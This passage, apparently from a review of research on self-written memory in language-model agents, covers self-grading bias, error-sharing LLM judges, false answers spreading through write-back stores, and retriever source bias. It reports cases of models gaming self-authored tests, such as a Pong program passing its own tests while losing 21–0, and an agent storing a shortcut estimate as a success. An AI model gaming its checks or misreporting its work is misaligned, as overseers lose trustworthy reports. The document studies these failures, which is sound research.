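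Song and Cai then let a language model choose the steps and tested whether the visit counts had a heavy tail, meaning that extremely high counts are far more common than under a bell curve. In a power law, which is one heavy-tailed distribution, the number of states with N visits is proportional to N^(−α). With an α of 2.35, the value for one of the scale-free runs, states with twice as many visits are about one-fifth as common. A truncated power law is similar but falls off faster at the highest counts.

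To judge the fit, they estimated how often data generated from the fitted curve would deviate from it at least as much as the real data did, and accepted the curve if this happened at least 10% of the time. On scale-free networks, two of the three language-model runs passed, at 57% and 27%, and the third failed at 8%. The modular and exponential networks passed, and the uniform network failed at 6%. None of the 54 random-walk cases passed.

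This contrast is weak. The random walks failed a test for a pure power law, whereas the language model's runs were judged against a truncated one, which fits more easily because it has an extra parameter. A heavier tail also didn't mean more concentration overall. The most-used 10% of memories received 47.7% of accesses under the random walker and 43.8% under the language model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that retrieval makes memory use more unequal, but it gives little reason to think a language model's choices add to the inequality.

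### When unequal use helps

In the same study, Song and Cai argue for concentration. Their controller ranks an agent's memories and gives the memory at rank r a share of the context proportional to r^(−τ). With τ = 1, the second memory gets half as much as the first and the tenth gets a tenth as much. The highest-ranked memories appear individually, and a short summary covers the rest.

They compared this ranking with three alternatives that used almost exactly the same amount of text, about 156 tokens per step. The table shows how often the agent mispredicted the next state.

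| How the context was divided | Errors, all states | Errors, least-visited half |
|---|---|---|
| By the observed ranking | 21.4% | 80.5% |
| Equally | 23.6% | 86.1% |
| By a shuffled ranking | 24.9% | 88.9% |
| By the reversed ranking | 26.7% | 91.7% |

Unequal shares improved predictions even for states the agent rarely visited, though it still got four out of five of those predictions wrong. A shuffled ranking did worse than equal shares, so unequal shares helped only when the ranking was informative. Popularity may not explain all of the improvement, because the controller ranks memories by their relevance to the current situation as well as by how well past transitions support them, and any ranking that reflects relevance should beat a random one.

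When the agent kept only its most frequently used memories, it mispredicted every step involving the least-visited states. It did equally badly with its full history and with only its most recent memories. The controller's advantage may come partly from its summary of low-ranked memories, which keeps some trace of them in the context. On LongMemEval, the controller reduced the text in the prompt by 24% without lowering overall accuracy.

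The format in which an agent reads its memories can change which ones it later uses. When the controller presented memories in a compact format instead of a wordy one, errors on rarely visited states fell from 85.6% to 80.5%. Song and Cai then replayed a fixed path, so that the agent visited the same states and retrieved the same memories in both formats. The difference almost disappeared, so the format had mattered mainly by changing where the agent went. A controller that ranks memories by past use therefore helps shape the record it relies on, and a low-ranked memory may need to be tried deliberately before anyone can tell whether its rank is right.

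## What happens when an agent grades the memories it reuses?

Counts and timestamps are easy to keep but don't show whether an entry helped. The agent's own grades are meant to show this, but an agent that can't recognise a mistake will store it as a success.

Asadolahi and colleagues studied this problem in stores of factual answers and in an agent that writes database queries.

### Wrong answers with good grades

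Suppose entry i has a grade rᵢ and a true value Uᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The self-grade bias is the difference:

bᵢ = rᵢ − Uᵢ

A wrong answer that the agent marks as correct has a bias of 1, and an accurate grade has a bias of 0.

Three models answered factual questions and graded their answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4-mini 54% and GPT-5.4 41%. This rate is the grader's leniency. These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers did not establish the correct answers in the same way for every store of answers. Claude's rate may also be too low. Elsewhere in the paper, Claude endorsed 144 of the 300 answers in one of its stores, and only 15 of those 144 were correct. It therefore endorsed 129 of at most 285 wrong answers, or at least 45%.

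Asadolahi and colleagues define the "Echo Gap" by two conditions. Wrong entries are overrated on average, and among the wrong entries, the most overrated are reused most. If nᵢ is the number of times the agent reuses entry i, the conditions are

E[b | U = 0] > 0 and Cov(b, n | U = 0) > 0

The second condition separates the Echo Gap from ordinary overconfidence, which is harmless if nothing depends on the grade. The factual stores met this condition when the grade determined the retrieval ranking, but this is almost automatic because a wrong entry has a true value of 0, so its bias equals its grade. Any retriever that is more likely to return highly graded entries is therefore also more likely to return overrated mistakes. It is more informative to measure how much extra exposure the mistakes get and how much damage they do.

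### More exposure and more trust

Suppose the chance of retrieving an entry with score Q is proportional to e^(Q/T). The temperature T controls how greedy the retriever is, and a low temperature strongly favours the top scores. In an honest store, W wrong entries score 0 and R correct ones score 1. Wrong entries then receive this share of retrievals:

W / (W + R · e^(1/T))

If the agent overrates every wrong entry by b, the share becomes

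W · e^(b/T) / (W · e^(b/T) + R · e^(1/T))

Suppose a store holds 10 wrong and 90 correct entries, with b = 0.5 and T = 0.5. Each wrong entry has a weight of 1, and each correct entry has a weight of e² ≈ 7.39. Without overrating, wrong entries receive 10 / (10 + 665), or 1.48% of retrievals. Overrating raises the weight of each wrong entry to e ≈ 2.72, so their share becomes 27.2 / (27.2 + 665), or 3.93%, about 2.65 times as large. This factor can't exceed e^(b/T), which is 2.72 here.

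A large factor can still mean a small problem. Even after the increase, wrong entries make up 10% of the store but less than 4% of retrievals. At a temperature of 0.1, the factor rises to about 148, but the wrong entries' share of retrievals is still below 0.1% because correct entries score higher. The danger is greatest when wrong entries get full marks (b = 1). The retriever then can't distinguish them from correct entries at any temperature, and they make up 10% of retrievals.

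Overrating can also do harm when retrieval ignores the score. Asadolahi and colleagues multiply an entry's chance of retrieval by a trust weight τ(Q), which represents how strongly the model relies on an entry with score Q. If only similarity decides what the agent retrieves, overrating a wrong entry multiplies its influence by

τ(b) / τ(0)

For example, if a model relies three times as heavily on a past case marked "correct" as on one marked "wrong", a mistake marked "correct" has three times the influence it should have. If the system also ranks cases by score, the effects of ranking and reliance multiply. The proof assumes that the model relies more on cases with higher scores, and only an experiment can show whether a real model does.

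### Writing mistakes back

Both factors compare two fixed stores. To follow a store over time, Asadolahi and colleagues use a simple model of write-back. Let p be the wrong share of the entries that the agent trusts. The agent's error rate on new tasks is

e(p) = e₀ + κ · p

up to a maximum of 1. Here e₀ is the error rate when no trusted entry is wrong, and κ measures how much trusted mistakes add to it. The grader endorses wrong answers at the leniency rate ℓ and correct answers at a rate s. The wrong share of newly trusted entries is therefore

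q(p) = e · ℓ / (e · ℓ + (1 − e) · s)

The store stops changing at a fixed point p\*, where q(p\*) = p\*. If κ is above zero, this point is higher than it would be without feedback. It is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out, if the slope of q is below 1 there:

κ · ℓ · s / (e\* · (ℓ − s) + s)² < 1

where e\* is the error rate at the fixed point.

The researchers measured these quantities on the 1,534 development questions in BIRD, a benchmark in which an agent answers questions about real databases by writing SQL queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past cases, and the grades did not affect the ranking. One model, which the paper doesn't name, planned, wrote and graded each query.

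The measured values were e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. Starting with no wrong entries, the model predicts that the wrong share of trusted entries will be 28% after one round, then 39%, 43% and 44%, before settling at 45%. The slope at that point is about 0.38, so the store is stable. If the other values stayed the same, κ would have to reach 0.68 for the wrong share to reach 100%. At that value, an agent that retrieves only wrong trusted entries gets every new answer wrong.

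The observed share was 42%. Asadolahi and colleagues take this as support for the feedback model, since the same calculation without feedback gives only 28%. But that calculation uses a failure rate of 32%, and the agent failed on 46% of questions. Putting 46% into the formula for q, with the measured ℓ and s, gives 42% without any feedback term. So the match shows that the grader's two rates are consistent with the store, but it doesn't show that wrong memories raised the error rate. An identical agent without memory failed more often, on 47.6% of questions.

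The evidence for κ has a similar weakness. The agent's error rate rose from 32% when none of the four retrieved cases was a trusted mistake to 61% when all four were, and the increase appeared at each of three difficulty levels. However, the retriever chooses cases because they resemble the current question, and the agent often gets similar questions wrong for the same reason. A further analysis points to this explanation. Recalculating the slope with the eight most similar cases raised it to 0.44, although the agent had read only four of them and the other four can't have misled it.

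Errors in BIRD's reference answers could add to the pattern. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, corrected 48 of 100 randomly chosen development questions. *MCI-SQL* (2026) separately corrected 412 examples in the development set. The same error often recurs within a database. In five questions about Californian schools, for instance, the reference query lacks a filter that separates schools from school districts. An agent that correctly adds the filter could fail all five questions, and its stored answers would look like mistakes that led to further mistakes. Some of the "wrong" answers counted in the 76% leniency figure may also have been right.

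The model is a strong simplification. It describes the whole store by one average, but a real agent may retrieve a few wrong entries constantly and others never. It assumes that errors rise linearly with the share of wrong entries and that the grader's leniency never changes. It also leaves out the content of the entries, so it can't describe one false answer spreading through copies of itself.

### Why rescaling the grades doesn't help

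If an agent grades too generously, a correction based only on the grade, such as lowering every grade, cannot separate a right entry from a wrong one with the same grade. If the correction also keeps the grades in the same order, a retriever that ranks by grade will return exactly the same entries as before.

Asadolahi and colleagues tested several such corrections on 50 answers to short factual questions from SimpleQA. The rank correlation between grades and correctness stayed at −0.08, slightly worse than chance. Two corrections fitted using the true answers raised it only to 0.08 and 0.10. Lowering every grade could still make a model rely less on what it reads, but this would affect good entries as well as bad ones.

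### Why a stronger judge may repeat the mistake

Correcting individual entries requires new information about each one. This usually comes from another language model acting as a judge, preferably a stronger one or one from a different company. The researchers had several such checkers re-grade Claude's stored answers, and compared these checkers with one that looked up outside evidence. They then lowered the scores of entries that each checker marked as doubtful.

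The table shows three results for each checker. Shared error is the correlation between the checker's errors and the self-grade bias. Accuracy is the correlation between the checker's scores and the truth. Improvement is how much the correlation between the stored scores and the truth changed from its starting value of 0.22.

| Checker | Shared error | Accuracy | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, asked repeatedly | −0.03 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
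| Claude as an adversarial judge | 0.36 | 0.22 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Checker with outside evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | +0.59 |

The larger GPT models were more accurate than the smallest one, but they also shared more of Claude's errors. When one model makes a plausible error about an obscure fact, another model may accept it. A checker that consults a document can also fail, perhaps by finding the wrong page, but that failure has little to do with Claude's own errors.

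Asadolahi and colleagues call the requirement the Error-Independence Assumption. A useful checker has to track the truth, and its errors must not follow the agent's own. To see why both matter, suppose a correction moves each stored score a fraction α of the way towards the checker's score. Write the checker's error as

ν = β · b + η

where β is the part that repeats the self-grade bias and η is unrelated noise. The remaining bias is then

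b′ = (1 − α(1 − β)) · b + α · η

If β is 1, the checker repeats the whole bias, and moving towards its score only adds noise. For smaller β, the largest possible reduction in the variance of the bias, as a fraction of the original variance, is

(1 − β)² / ((1 − β)² + v)

where v is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the original bias. With v = 0.25, a fully independent checker can remove 80% of the variance. A checker with β = 0.5 can remove 50%, and one with β = 0.8 only 14%.

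Asadolahi and colleagues describe error independence as a necessary condition for correction, but their formula supports a weaker claim, since a checker that repeats half of the bias still helps. The experiment also can't separate the effect of independence from that of accuracy, because the checker with outside evidence was much better on both. Part of the shared error also comes from how the errors are calculated. Each is a score minus the same true value, so the errors can correlate even if the judge's score and the self-grade are unrelated.

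Studies of other tasks confirm that language models acting as judges share many errors. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

judges with unrelated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, or 5.1% of the test, when independent judges would have done so on fewer than one.

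Using judges from different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel outperformed every individual judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent votes, and found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Agreement can be especially misleading on hard questions. When all three GPT models in the table agreed about one of Claude's answers, they were right only 21% of the time.

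### Lowering grades without knowing the answer

On BIRD, Asadolahi and colleagues tested a correction called LUCID, which looks for signs that a query went wrong. It flags a query in any of three situations:

- The query produces an error, takes too long or gives different results when run twice.
- It returns nothing although the question expects an answer.
- It filters on a name or other text that does not appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from another case.

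When LUCID flags a query that the agent marked as correct, it lowers the stored grade from 1 to 0. The agent can still retrieve the query, but it now comes back marked as wrong. LUCID's checks require no extra language model calls and never use the reference answer.

These checks miss most mistakes, because a wrong query often runs normally and returns a plausible result. What matters is whether the flagged entries are usually wrong. If lowering a wrong entry's grade brings a gain g and lowering a correct entry's grade causes a loss h, the correction helps when the wrong share of flagged entries is above

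h / (g + h)

If wrongly discounting a good entry does as much harm as discounting a bad one does good, this threshold is 50%. LUCID's flags were right 90% of the time, while about 46% of all entries were wrong. If the harm were nine times the benefit, discounting the entries LUCID flagged would only break even.

The agent with LUCID answered 56.9% of the 1,534 questions correctly, compared with 54.0% for the self-graded agent and 52.4% for the agent without memory. Self-graded memory therefore led to about 25 more correct answers than no memory, perhaps because a case with a wrong answer can still show which tables a query needs. LUCID led to about 44 more than self-graded memory.

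LUCID's gain is better evidence for the effect of trust than the slope κ is, because the two memory agents used the same retriever, prompts and task order, and the correction changed only the grades the model saw. However, the experiment didn't include an agent with the same number of grades lowered at random, so the gain might come partly from making the model more sceptical in general. The researchers did run this control on the store of factual answers, and there lowering grades at random made the scores worse.

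The averages come from two task orders. LUCID led by 1.9 points in one and 3.9 in the other. Memory agents' scores can vary considerably between runs. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran one such agent three times on the same 180 web tasks, and its success rate differed by up to 7.8 points. Scores on a test with 1,534 questions should vary less, but two runs are too few to measure the gain precisely.

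### When self-judged experience helps

The same grader can produce a good store on easy tasks and a bad one on hard tasks, where the agent has the most to learn. With the leniency and sensitivity measured on BIRD, about 9% of the trusted entries would be wrong for an agent that fails on 10% of its tasks, and 88% for one that fails on 90%. Claude's store of factual answers is close to the second case, since 129 of the 144 answers it endorsed were wrong.

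How the agent uses the grade matters too. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had agents judge their own attempts and extract short lessons from both successes and failures. The retriever chose lessons by similarity, so the grade affected how the agent wrote a lesson but not how the lesson ranked. On 684 web-browsing tasks, the memory raised success rates by 8.3 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the shopping tasks, the Flash agent solved 46.5% when it stored lessons only from successes and 49.7% when it also stored lessons from failures. Failures can therefore be useful, as long as the agent doesn't mistake them for successes and learn the wrong lesson.

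The judge in that study graded 72.7% of attempts correctly. Ouyang and colleagues also simulated judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time, and the agents' success rates hardly changed. But they simulated the errors by flipping correct labels at random, which made the errors independent of the agent's beliefs. The test therefore doesn't show that the method works when the judge makes the same mistakes as the agent.

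Self-grading also did not reduce accuracy in a medical test. In *EATS*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) built an agent that answers questions about chest X-rays using specialised image-analysis programs. After each case, the model Qwen3-VL 32B scored how useful each program's output had been. Accuracy was 65.2% with these scores, 65.1% with scores based on the correct answers and 64.0% without memory. Because the model was grading the output of other programs, it had evidence beyond its own answer, although one of its five criteria was whether the output agreed with that answer. Memory also raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, so bad grades could not have lowered it much.

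Self-grading can fail badly when the agent controls the test. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs to play Atari games and the tests for those programs. GPT-5.5's Pong program got a perfect score on the model's own tests but lost its real games 21–0. When a hidden outside test was used to reject changes that made a program worse, GPT-5.5's average score in Breakout rose from 7.4 to 15.2.

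Even accurate grades don't guarantee useful lessons. Ye and colleagues tested ReasoningBank again with GPT-5-mini and gave it the true result of every task. In the benchmark's usual order, which starts with easier tasks, memory raised the success rate by 1.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. When they shuffled the tasks, the success rate was 4.5 points lower with memory than without it.

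When a map website failed to load, the agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path over the Earth's surface, although the task called for the website's route planner. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, so the agent stored the method as a success and retrieved it more and more often. The grade was accurate for that task, but it did not measure whether the method would work on the next one.

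## Can one false answer take over a memory that the agent writes itself?

An error can spread through write-back alone, even without a good grade. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* studies this loop in a very simple form, with one question, no grades and no usage-based scores.

### One question, asked 150 times

The researchers invented a company and gave it a figure, such as third-quarter revenue of 28.35 million. They made a false version that differed in one digit, 28.36 million. The store began with ten entries, each giving either the true or the false figure. At each of 150 steps, a program picked eight entries at random, the model read them and answered the question, and the program added the answer to the store. The program never deleted or changed an entry, so the store grew to 160 entries.

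In the main experiment, nine of the ten starting entries were false. Five open models (Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4, Granite 4.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen3 8B) each worked on 44 invented topics, for a total of 220 runs. No model could have learned the figures in training, and the prompt didn't warn that entries might be wrong, so a model that repeated what seven of its eight entries stated was using its evidence sensibly.

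The copy function γ(φ) is the probability that the model gives a false answer when a fraction φ of the entries it has just retrieved are false. The researchers measured it by counting answers during the runs. The table shows it for two models.

| False entries among the eight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 10% | 93% | 100% |
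| Ministral 8B | 3% | 4% | 10% | 21% | 33% | 71% | 86% | 100% |

Let f be the false share of the whole store and n the number of entries. Averaging the copy function over random draws of eight entries gives γ_eff(f), the overall chance that the next answer is false. The false share then changes at each step by about

df/dt = (γ_eff(f) − f) / n

If 60% of a store's 50 entries are false and the next answer added has a 40% chance of being false, the false share falls by 0.4 percentage points on average. In a store of 500 entries, it falls by 0.04 points, because one new entry is a smaller share of the total.

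### Most stores end near one of two extremes

Of the 220 runs, 173 ended with more than 51% of entries false and 39 with less than 31% false. Only eight runs (3.6%) ended in between, compared with the 20.6% expected from an even spread. These cut-offs came from 15 earlier runs, none of which had ended between them. The earlier runs had split eight to seven between the two outcomes, but they covered only three topics.

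Two Gemma runs diverged even though the model first read seven false entries and one true one in both. In one run, it answered with the true figure and went on to give it in 148 of 150 answers. In the other, it answered with the false figure and never gave the true one. That run's store ended 99.4% false, the highest share possible because the original true entry remained.

The final false share averaged 79% across the 220 runs, but only 18 runs ended within ten points of that average, while 150 ended within ten points of the median, 98%. The average can also mislead about the effect of a remedy. If it fell from 79% to 70%, every store might have improved slightly, or about one store in nine might have gone from almost entirely false to mostly clean.

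A single false entry can take over the memory. When Gemma's store started with one false entry and nine true ones, 10 of 20 runs (50%) ended with mostly false entries. That share was 70%, 75% and 68% when the store started with three, five and nine false entries, so it made surprisingly little difference whether true or false entries were in the majority at the start.

### What the equation does not explain

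The equation tracks an average and gives only one path from each starting point, so it can't produce two outcomes from the same start. According to the equation, four of the five models should have ended with clean stores. When 90% of entries were false, these models' calculated chance of a false answer was below 90%, so the false share should have fallen. But each model's store ended up mostly false in 68% to 82% of runs.

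Part of the mismatch arises because the formula treats the eight retrieved entries as independent draws, which gives Gemma an 80% chance of a false first answer. But eight entries drawn from nine false and one true always include at least seven false ones, so the chance is actually 0.8 · 0.93 + 0.2 · 1.00, or about 94%.

The researchers also tested two explanations based on store size, and their data contradicted both. They thought that outcomes were decided early because each entry counts for more in a small store. The direction of change after two steps did predict the outcome in 12 of the first 15 runs. But the limit on how far one entry can move the share allows either outcome until step 49, so it can't explain a decision at step two. They also expected final shares to vary less between runs when the store started larger. Starting with eight times as many entries should have reduced the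 spread by a factor of 2.83, but it reduced it by a factor of only 1.07. They concluded that successive answers within a run are not independent, but did not determine why.

The copy function predicts better in a simulation that keeps the randomness of retrieval. Measured on only three topics, it predicted that 9% of Gemma's runs would end mostly false, and measured on all 44, it predicted 61%. The actual figure was 68%. When the researchers measured it on half of the topics and predicted the results for the other half, the error averaged seven to eight percentage points across models. The copy function can therefore predict how often false answers take over, provided that it is measured on many topics similar to those in the test.

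However, using one function for all topics hides large differences between them. Gemma gave no true answer in 28 of its 44 runs. If it had the same 93% chance of copying on every topic when seven of eight entries were false, this would happen in only about a fifth of runs. The low values in the table also come from a selected group of topics. Since the store starts with one true entry, the retriever can return two true entries only after the model has given the true answer. The columns for six or fewer false entries therefore leave out every topic on which Gemma always repeated the false figure.

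Another result suggests that the topic matters more than the model. In a later test, the researchers added 45 true entries early in the run. On four of nine topics, the stores of all five models still ended mostly false on average, while on the other five topics they ended mostly clean. Something about the names or digits may make the models more likely to give one figure than the other. The models also ran at temperature zero, a setting that makes them choose the most likely words, so a model that gives a figure once will probably give it again, which could explain why successive answers are not independent.

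### Real facts and larger models

False answers took over much less often when the question had a real answer. A repeat of the experiment used 36 places and their capitals, with another real capital planted as the false answer. It included 360 runs with Granite and Ministral from each starting point. With nine false entries out of ten at the start, 17% of runs ended with mostly false entries. With one out of ten, 5% did. Knowledge from training explains part of this difference, but perhaps not all of it. When every entry gave the same false answer, the models always copied it for invented figures, but they copied it less often for real facts, even the ones they had learned least well.

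A simple rule described whether the share of false entries, f, rose or fell in these runs. When f is small, a draw of eight entries contains a false one with a probability of about 8f, so f grows if the model copies a lone false entry more than one eighth of the time. This rule matched 353 of the 360 runs that started with one false entry. But the copying rate came from the same runs, and since most of them stayed clean, always predicting a decline would probably have scored well too.

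Disagreement among the false entries didn't protect the store. With three different false figures, 87% of runs ended mostly false when the figures were close together and 97% when they were far apart, but only 7% did with three different wrong capitals. The copy function depended on how many of the retrieved entries were false, and hardly on whether they agreed.

Larger commercial models did no better on invented figures. Starting from nine false entries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20. The combined rate was 85% (34 of 40), although the researchers had predicted less than half. A summary figure in the paper gives 78.6% for these models, but that appears to be a labelling mistake, because 78.6% is the rate for the five open models (173 of 220). A more capable model has no particular advantage here, since its training gives it no way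 to tell which invented figure is right.

### Retrieval by similarity

The main experiment picks entries at random, whereas most agents rank them by similarity to the question. When the researchers switched to an embedding model, the result depended much more on whether most entries were true or false at the start. The share of runs ending mostly false fell from 53% to 3% when one of the ten starting entries was false, and rose from 93% to 100% when nine were.

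The question doesn't contain the figure needed to answer it, so true and false entries are almost equally similar to the question. In a preliminary check, the retriever returned the same eight entries on 59 consecutive steps. The agent kept adding answers during those steps, but the retriever never returned them, so they couldn't affect later answers. Random retrieval brings new entries into the context, so a figure that appears in only a minority of entries can spread.

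In another test, the researchers reserved some of the eight places for the top-ranked entries and filled the rest at random. Starting with one false entry, 45% of runs ended mostly false with no reserved places, 35% with two, 15% with four, 20% with six and 0% with all eight. The researchers suspected that these differences came from how much the number of false entries in the context varied from step to step, but the results didn't match that variation closely enough to confirm it.

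In a real store, entries about the same fact usually differ in wording, and so do the questions. Retrieval is therefore probably less fixed than in this test, but it isn't random. This makes the takeover rates under random retrieval poor estimates for a deployed agent, particularly one whose store starts with mostly correct entries.

### Four attempts to keep the store clean

The first remedy was to add true entries from outside, as an operator might do after checking a fact. Each version of this remedy started with nine false entries in the store and added the same number of true ones, but at different times. Each figure in the table is the number of runs, out of 15, that ended mostly false.

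| When the true entries arrived | 15 true entries | 45 true entries |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 7% |
| Spread evenly | 33% | 20% |
| Late | 40% | 47% |
| Never | 47% | 47% |

True entries work better when added early, partly because the store is still small. Adding 15 true entries to a store of ten, nine of them false, lowers the false share from 90% to 36%. Adding 15 to a store of 160 that is 90% false lowers it only to 82%. Early true entries also change the model's next answers, which then become entries themselves.

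A single run changes these figures by seven points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. But a larger test with 44 topics and 45, 75 or 120 true entries found the same order each time. Early checks often failed in that test. Even with 45 true entries added early, the average false share was 59% of the highest possible.

The second remedy was a gate that admitted an answer to the store only if it agreed with the majority of the retrieved entries. The gate helped or did no harm in all five models when stores started mostly clean, but it drove every model's store to about 99% false when they started mostly false. In the mostly false stores, at least seven of the eight entries retrieved at the start were false, so the gate rejected true answers, even from models that could otherwise have cleaned up their stores. The gate was very simple, and the researchers note that other systems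 also consider factors such as novelty and confidence.

The third remedy, labeling each entry with its source, reduced takeovers in only two of the five models. The rate of false answers fell from 80% to 22% in one model but rose from 31% to 58% in another. Labels helped only when they correlated with accuracy, and you can't tell whether an entry is right from the fact that an agent wrote it. Random labels did harm, leaving stores 86% false on average, well above the 66% midpoint between the results for accurate and misleading labels.

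The fourth remedy replaced one of the eight retrieved entries with the agent's own previous answer. When the store started mostly clean, this helped or did no harm in four of five models, but on one of the three topics it did so in only three. It had no clear effect when the store started mostly false. A previous answer adds no new evidence, so it can only make the agent more consistent.

### Stores that can overwrite an entry

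An append-only store keeps its true entries no matter how many false ones are added. In stores where 90% of the entries were false, four of the models gave the true figure in 13% to 23% of single attempts. But when the researchers drew eight new sets of entries and asked again with each set, the true figure came up at least once for 63% to 75% of items. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't mean the information is gone, although picking the right answer from the eight requires outside evidence.

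A memory that can replace its entries can lose false ones as well as true ones. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps only four entries for each task: the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the failed attempt that has since proved most useful, and the latest failure. A new attempt either replaces one of these or leaves no lasting entry.

Their analysis treats each place in such a store as switching between clean and wrong. If a clean entry turns wrong with probability a at each step, and a wrong one turns clean with probability b, the long-run wrong share is

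a / (a + b)

With a = 2% and b = 18%, the error rate settles at 10% wherever it starts. An append-only store has no b, because wrong entries are never corrected. The agent can only add correct entries to outnumber them.

This calculation assumes that a and b don't depend on what else is in the store. If wrong entries lead the agent to write more wrong ones, a rises as errors accumulate. A store could then stay mostly wrong for a long time, even though every entry can be replaced. Yang and colleagues did not estimate either rate, because that would require rerunning tasks with and without particular entries.

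One experiment tested how long planted noise survives in an agent's memory. The agent worked on operating-system tasks, and 10% of the entries in its first-round store were noise. After ten rounds, noise made up 0.15% of the store whose entries could be replaced and 1.02% of the store of MemRL, which gives every attempt its own entry. Dilution could account for MemRL's figure, since ten rounds of equal size would reduce 10% to 1% without removing anything. The 0.15% figure is evidence that replacement removes noise. But the test counted only planted entries, so it doesn't show what happens to errors that the agent writes itself.

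According to *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, deployed stores usually fall between these two types, because they keep adding entries but search only a limited window of them. The researchers did not measure that case.

### Generated text in a search engine

An earlier experiment found a similar loop in a search collection that five models wrote to. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) started with human-written documents and 200 questions from each of four question sets. The models, which included GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA2-13B-Chat, each answered every question, and all their answers went into the collection. In each later round, the models read the top five search results before answering, and their new answers went in too.

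After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. The share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results fell by about a fifth between the first and last rounds, but the models' own answers stayed about as accurate.

These two results are compatible because the search results polarised by question. By the tenth round, nearly all of the top five documents contained the right answer for questions a model answered correctly, while almost none did for questions it answered wrongly. The models were already failing on the second group, so losing the correct documents there barely changed their scores. But this made those errors harder to correct, since someone searching for the right answer would no longer find it near the top.

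Volume could explain much of the displacement. Ten rounds of answers from five models produce 50 generated texts per question, enough to fill the top 50 results. The generated texts also address the exact question, so a search engine may rank them highly because they are relevant. After the first round, generated texts took 81% of the top five places for one question set with an embedding-based retriever, but only 34% with BM25, which matches words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that either bias or real relevance could explain the preference for generated texts.

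Later work separated the two by comparing passages with the same meaning. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers for source bias, which means ranking a generated version of a passage above the human-written one although it is no more relevant. The test used 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with generated versions. The five retrievers trained on large sets of relevance labels, which mark the passages that answer a query, favoured generated text on every dataset, although some of the differences could be due to chance. General-purpose and unsupervised retrievers had mixed preferences.

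Training on relevance labels appears to cause much of this bias. When Huang and colleagues trained three unsupervised retrievers on such labels, the retrievers' preferences moved towards generated text in 34 of 42 comparisons. One likely reason is that passages labelled relevant differ in style from the rest and, like generated text, are more predictable to a language model. But predictability alone correlated only very weakly with the retrievers' scores, so other features of style must also matter. Balancing these features in the training data reduced the bias, as did removing the corresponding component from the embeddings.

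In an agent's memory, source bias matters mainly when the agent's own notes share an index with text that people wrote, such as manuals, emails or corrections from a user. A retriever that prefers generated text could rank the agent's summary of a manual above the manual itself, even if the summary contains a mistake. If the agent wrote nearly everything in the store, this preference favours no entry in particular, and false answers spread mainly through copying.

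## Does reusing past experience make agents narrower or less successful?

False or repetitive memory entries matter only if they change what an agent does. They may make it succeed less often or try fewer different approaches. These effects can occur separately, since an agent can succeed by always taking the same good route or fail despite trying many. Most experiments measure only how often agents succeed, not how varied their behaviour is.

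### Following the nearest precedent

Xiong and colleagues measured experience-following by computing running averages of two similarities as each agent worked through its tasks, one between the current task and the retrieved tasks and one between the agent's output and the recorded outputs. As an agent added records, its store held closer matches, and the two averages rose together. The same pattern appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

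This correlation doesn't prove that the agents were copying. Similar questions about hospital data need similar database code, so an agent without memory would also answer them similarly. A better test keeps the task the same and changes the agent's record of past experience. Zhao and colleagues did this by emptying the raw records or replacing them with records of unrelated tasks, and found that agents depend on their raw records.

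Condensed lessons can help even when the agent ignores their content. ReasoningBank stores only these lessons, and removing them lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on all four groups of web tasks tested. But garbled lessons, irrelevant lessons and strings of meaningless symbols worked about as well as the real ones, so part of the benefit may come from having any text at that point in the prompt.

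Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why agents disregard lessons. Many lessons are too vague to guide an action. The model also gives more weight to the latest steps of the current task. And on factual questions, it can often answer without them.

A lesson can't sustain a loop if the agent ignores it. But these tests measured only how often agents succeeded. An agent could take a different route after reading a different lesson and still succeed equally often, so the tests are weaker evidence about variety than about success.

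### Which attempts to keep

Agents follow raw records closely, so the choice of records matters. Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for choosing records, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. The table shows each agent's success rate.

| What the agent added to its store | Hospital records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
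| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
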